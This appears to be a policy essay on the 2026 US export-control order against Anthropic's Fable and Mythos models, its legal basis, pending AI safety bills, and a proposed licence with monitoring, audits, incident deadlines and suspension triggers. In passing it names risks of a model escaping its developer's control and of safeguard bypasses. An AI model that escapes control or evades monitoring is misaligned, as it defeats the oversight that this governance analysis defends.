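The government did find a way to compel Anthropic in June 2026, by using export law. The Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

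- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The order covers a request to Fable from abroad only if export law controls the model and answering the request counts as exporting it. For example, when a developer in Toronto asks Fable to repair a billing program, the developer receives a page of code, but the model's weights stay on servers in the United States.

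The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. Export law controls "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no such item. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* presents this exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic. It would be stronger for Fable, which anyone could use, than for Mythos.

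It is even harder to show that answering a request is an export. A company can export technology by sending it abroad or by releasing it to a foreign national in the United States, which is called a deemed export. Letting an engineer from India open a file of controlled designs in Boston is an example. But in a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

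Earlier official opinions also favour Anthropic. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on this advice, and BIS still had all three opinions on its website when it sent the letter.

The government's best reply may be that if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, access to those answers might amount to a slow release of the model. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares the answers with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

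The comparison is fair, though distillation on the scale of Alibaba's campaigns is a more serious threat than one person reverse-engineering a program. But the argument applies only to bulk collection. Besides Alibaba, the order covered developers who were not copying Fable, such as one in Toronto asking about a billing program.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself. If Fable explained how to build an item already under export control, the user would clearly have received that information. This theory would suit a restricted resumption because it covers dangerous answers but not billing programs. But the June letter named the two models, not particular answers.

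The order was also much broader than its legal basis. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

The order probably went beyond export law where it covered ordinary customers. It had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because handing over weights is much more like releasing a technology than letting customers use the model is.

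Other existing powers also fit poorly. Sanctions law can cover services, and the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia, but the statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules. Every developer would then know which models the control covered, but the dispute over remote access would remain.

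### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

A court might have settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the US government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion had lost access to the model because it employed developers in Canada. The company argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), that it had a contractual right to use Fable.

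Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once the government lifted the order, so no judge ruled on that question. The government can issue a similar order again and another company can challenge it, which leaves a poor legal basis for a restriction that has to last for years.

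Congress could remove some of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access as well as exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, and there is no sign of Senate action since. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

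The bill's existence weakens the government's case for the June order. Its Senate sponsors said that the export statute does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). If BIS already had power over remote access, Congress would have had less reason to propose granting it.

The two versions of the bill differ in how they would affect access to AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's access to any controlled item through a network, including the internet. It could apply to a query if the government had first made the model a controlled item. The Senate version is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, an unofficial summary, it covers only cloud infrastructure (rented computing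 power) and only people and organisations from listed countries such as China. Someone who types a question into Fable is not renting infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also describes that definition as too narrow, although its concern is access to chips. If Congress wants to regulate access to models, it should name them in the bill.

### What the main proposals would add

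The executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the shutdown, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

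Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines similar legislation. The European Union's AI Act is already law.

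| Measure | Who tests the model | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
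| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government can block risky training |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, or experts working for it | The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses |

The SAFE AI Act would help most with a restricted resumption. Its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release. This would help with risks from a developer's own staff and agents, which customer controls do not cover. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

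Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If a pause ended before then, the government could halt a returning model but would have few rules to apply to it.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and larger developers would have further duties. This computation threshold is easy to apply, but a distilled model trained with much less computation might still have a restricted capability. A resumption law should therefore also cover any model found in testing to have a restricted capability.

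Weight security gets less attention than testing. The *Great American AI Act*, FRONTIER's forerunner, would have directed CAISI to write voluntary security guidelines, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on, but does not define "adequate".

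The American bills' main provisions also cover whether a developer may release a model, not which customers it may then serve. A regulator could test and approve a model in March, then have no say in June when the developer doubles the number of people who can use the unrestricted version. If models are brought back with dangerous capabilities restricted, they need rules that still apply after release.

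### What a resumption licence would contain

A resumption licence would be a government's permission to offer a paused model, valid only while the developer meets its conditions. It should name the model, list each restricted capability and state whether the developer has removed or blocked that capability. It should also set out who may use the fuller version, how the developer checks them and what it monitors. The developer should be free to tighten a control immediately but need approval to loosen one. Under this rule, Anthropic could have added its new classifier in June without approval, but would have needed approval in September to let the public use its model to search for software flaws.

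The licence needs to set a level of protection for the model's weights that inspectors can check. RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, is a reasonable minimum. A government that mainly fears theft by other states would have to require SL4, which might delay the model's return.

#### Outside audits

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal framework calls for severe-risk evaluations and outside audits that rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for any claim that a model can't help with a biological weapon, but less serious for access controls, because much of the work of checking them is ordinary auditing. An auditor can already check who holds an account, what evidence supported each approval, and how long the company took to revoke access for people who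 left.

Samples have limits, though. If a share q of approvals is improper, the chance that a random sample of n accounts contains none of them is about

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a developer has 10,000 licensed accounts and approved 150 of them improperly. An auditor who checked 200 at random would miss all 150 about 5% of the time. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence that improper approvals are rare, but it could easily miss one dishonest customer, so auditors should also look closely at the riskiest accounts.

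In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a federal AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

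#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours from the end of their assessment to report an imminent danger. If the assessment took three weeks, the government might not learn of the danger until more than three weeks after the first signs. The deadline in a resumption licence should start when someone at the company has good reason to suspect an incident.

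A company should report a loss of weights within 24 hours, even if it is still unsure what happened. OpenAI already expects its biology customers to report suspected misuse that quickly. Developers could have 72 hours to report an access leak or a bypass that opens a whole class of dangerous tasks, and could report minor bypasses once a month. Otherwise officials would receive so many reports that they might overlook an urgent one.

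#### Triggers for suspending access

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amazon's bypass would almost certainly not have met this test. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

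The test is too demanding for a model that the government already considers dangerous. If monitoring failed for a week, nobody could show that a disaster was imminent, but the main reason for allowing the model back would have gone. A licence should therefore suspend access when a control fails, in proportion to the failure:

- If one customer resells access, the developer closes that customer's account and checks similar ones.
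- If a bypass works on many dangerous tasks, the developer blocks the whole subject for the public until it has a repair.
- If monitoring stops working, nobody uses the version with fewer safeguards until it works again.
- If the weights leak, the regulator reviews the entire licence. It may decide against switching the model off, because defenders may need it more than before.

The developer must be able to carry out these steps. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Homeland Security could order developers to do so. Regular drills would show whether developers can do this, and whether hospitals and other customers can switch to an older model in time.

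When a regulator suspends access to a model, it should tell the developer which condition was broken and what would restore access, and a court should be able to review the decision. In an emergency, the regulator may have to act first and explain within a few days. It can keep the details of a bypass secret while publishing how serious it was.

### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

Access controls give someone, at present mostly the developer, the power to decide who may use the best models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes how organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with a model that finds more flaws may win customers from a firm that has better staff but lacks the model.

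Arguably, someone has to choose who gets access for as long as the capability is dangerous, and the developer knows most about the model. This justifies letting the developer process applications, but not letting it write the criteria or hear appeals against its own decisions. A public body could write the criteria and hear the appeals. One of the fellows announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) is working on a related proposal to add independent assessment and published criteria for "trusted partners" to the June executive order.

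A government with this power could also misuse it, for example by delaying approval for a company that had criticised it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the executive order relies on a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot see which models it covers or why. The EU's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, a published law, define those powers. RUSI warns that without shared standards, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. A company already in dispute with the government would find it hard to refuse even a nominally voluntary request.

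This argument is strong against unwritten powers but weaker against a licence. In June the government removed two models from the market without any licensing law, published criteria or completed court review. A well-drafted statute would limit officials as well as developers. Officials could still interpret even clear criteria unfairly, so the right to go to court would matter a great deal.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. A small developer might not be able to afford the security and audits that a licence requires, leaving the market to firms that can. The government could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to models with a restricted capability and by helping small developers pay for audits. It should not lower the security standard for small developers, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whoever trained the model.

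### Countries outside the United States

Foreign users have little say over an American licence. RUSI argues that the June order will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open weights. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

The government replies that the policy is meant to exclude some users. It does not want Chinese military intelligence to use Mythos, and a foreign customer may be harder to investigate or prosecute. These are good reasons to refuse particular organisations, but not to refuse a hospital in Lyon that would pass every check an American hospital passes.

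Governments could agree to recognise each other's checks. For example, a French authority would verify a hospital applying for access and investigate any misuse, and the American regulator would accept its decision unless it had specific evidence against the applicant. The United States could also give partner governments advance notice of a suspension, except in an emergency, and guarantee that older models would stay available. Partners would still depend on the United States to keep its promises, so some would reasonably continue to build alternatives. As part of the agreement, the United States could ask them to apply the same restrictions to those models.
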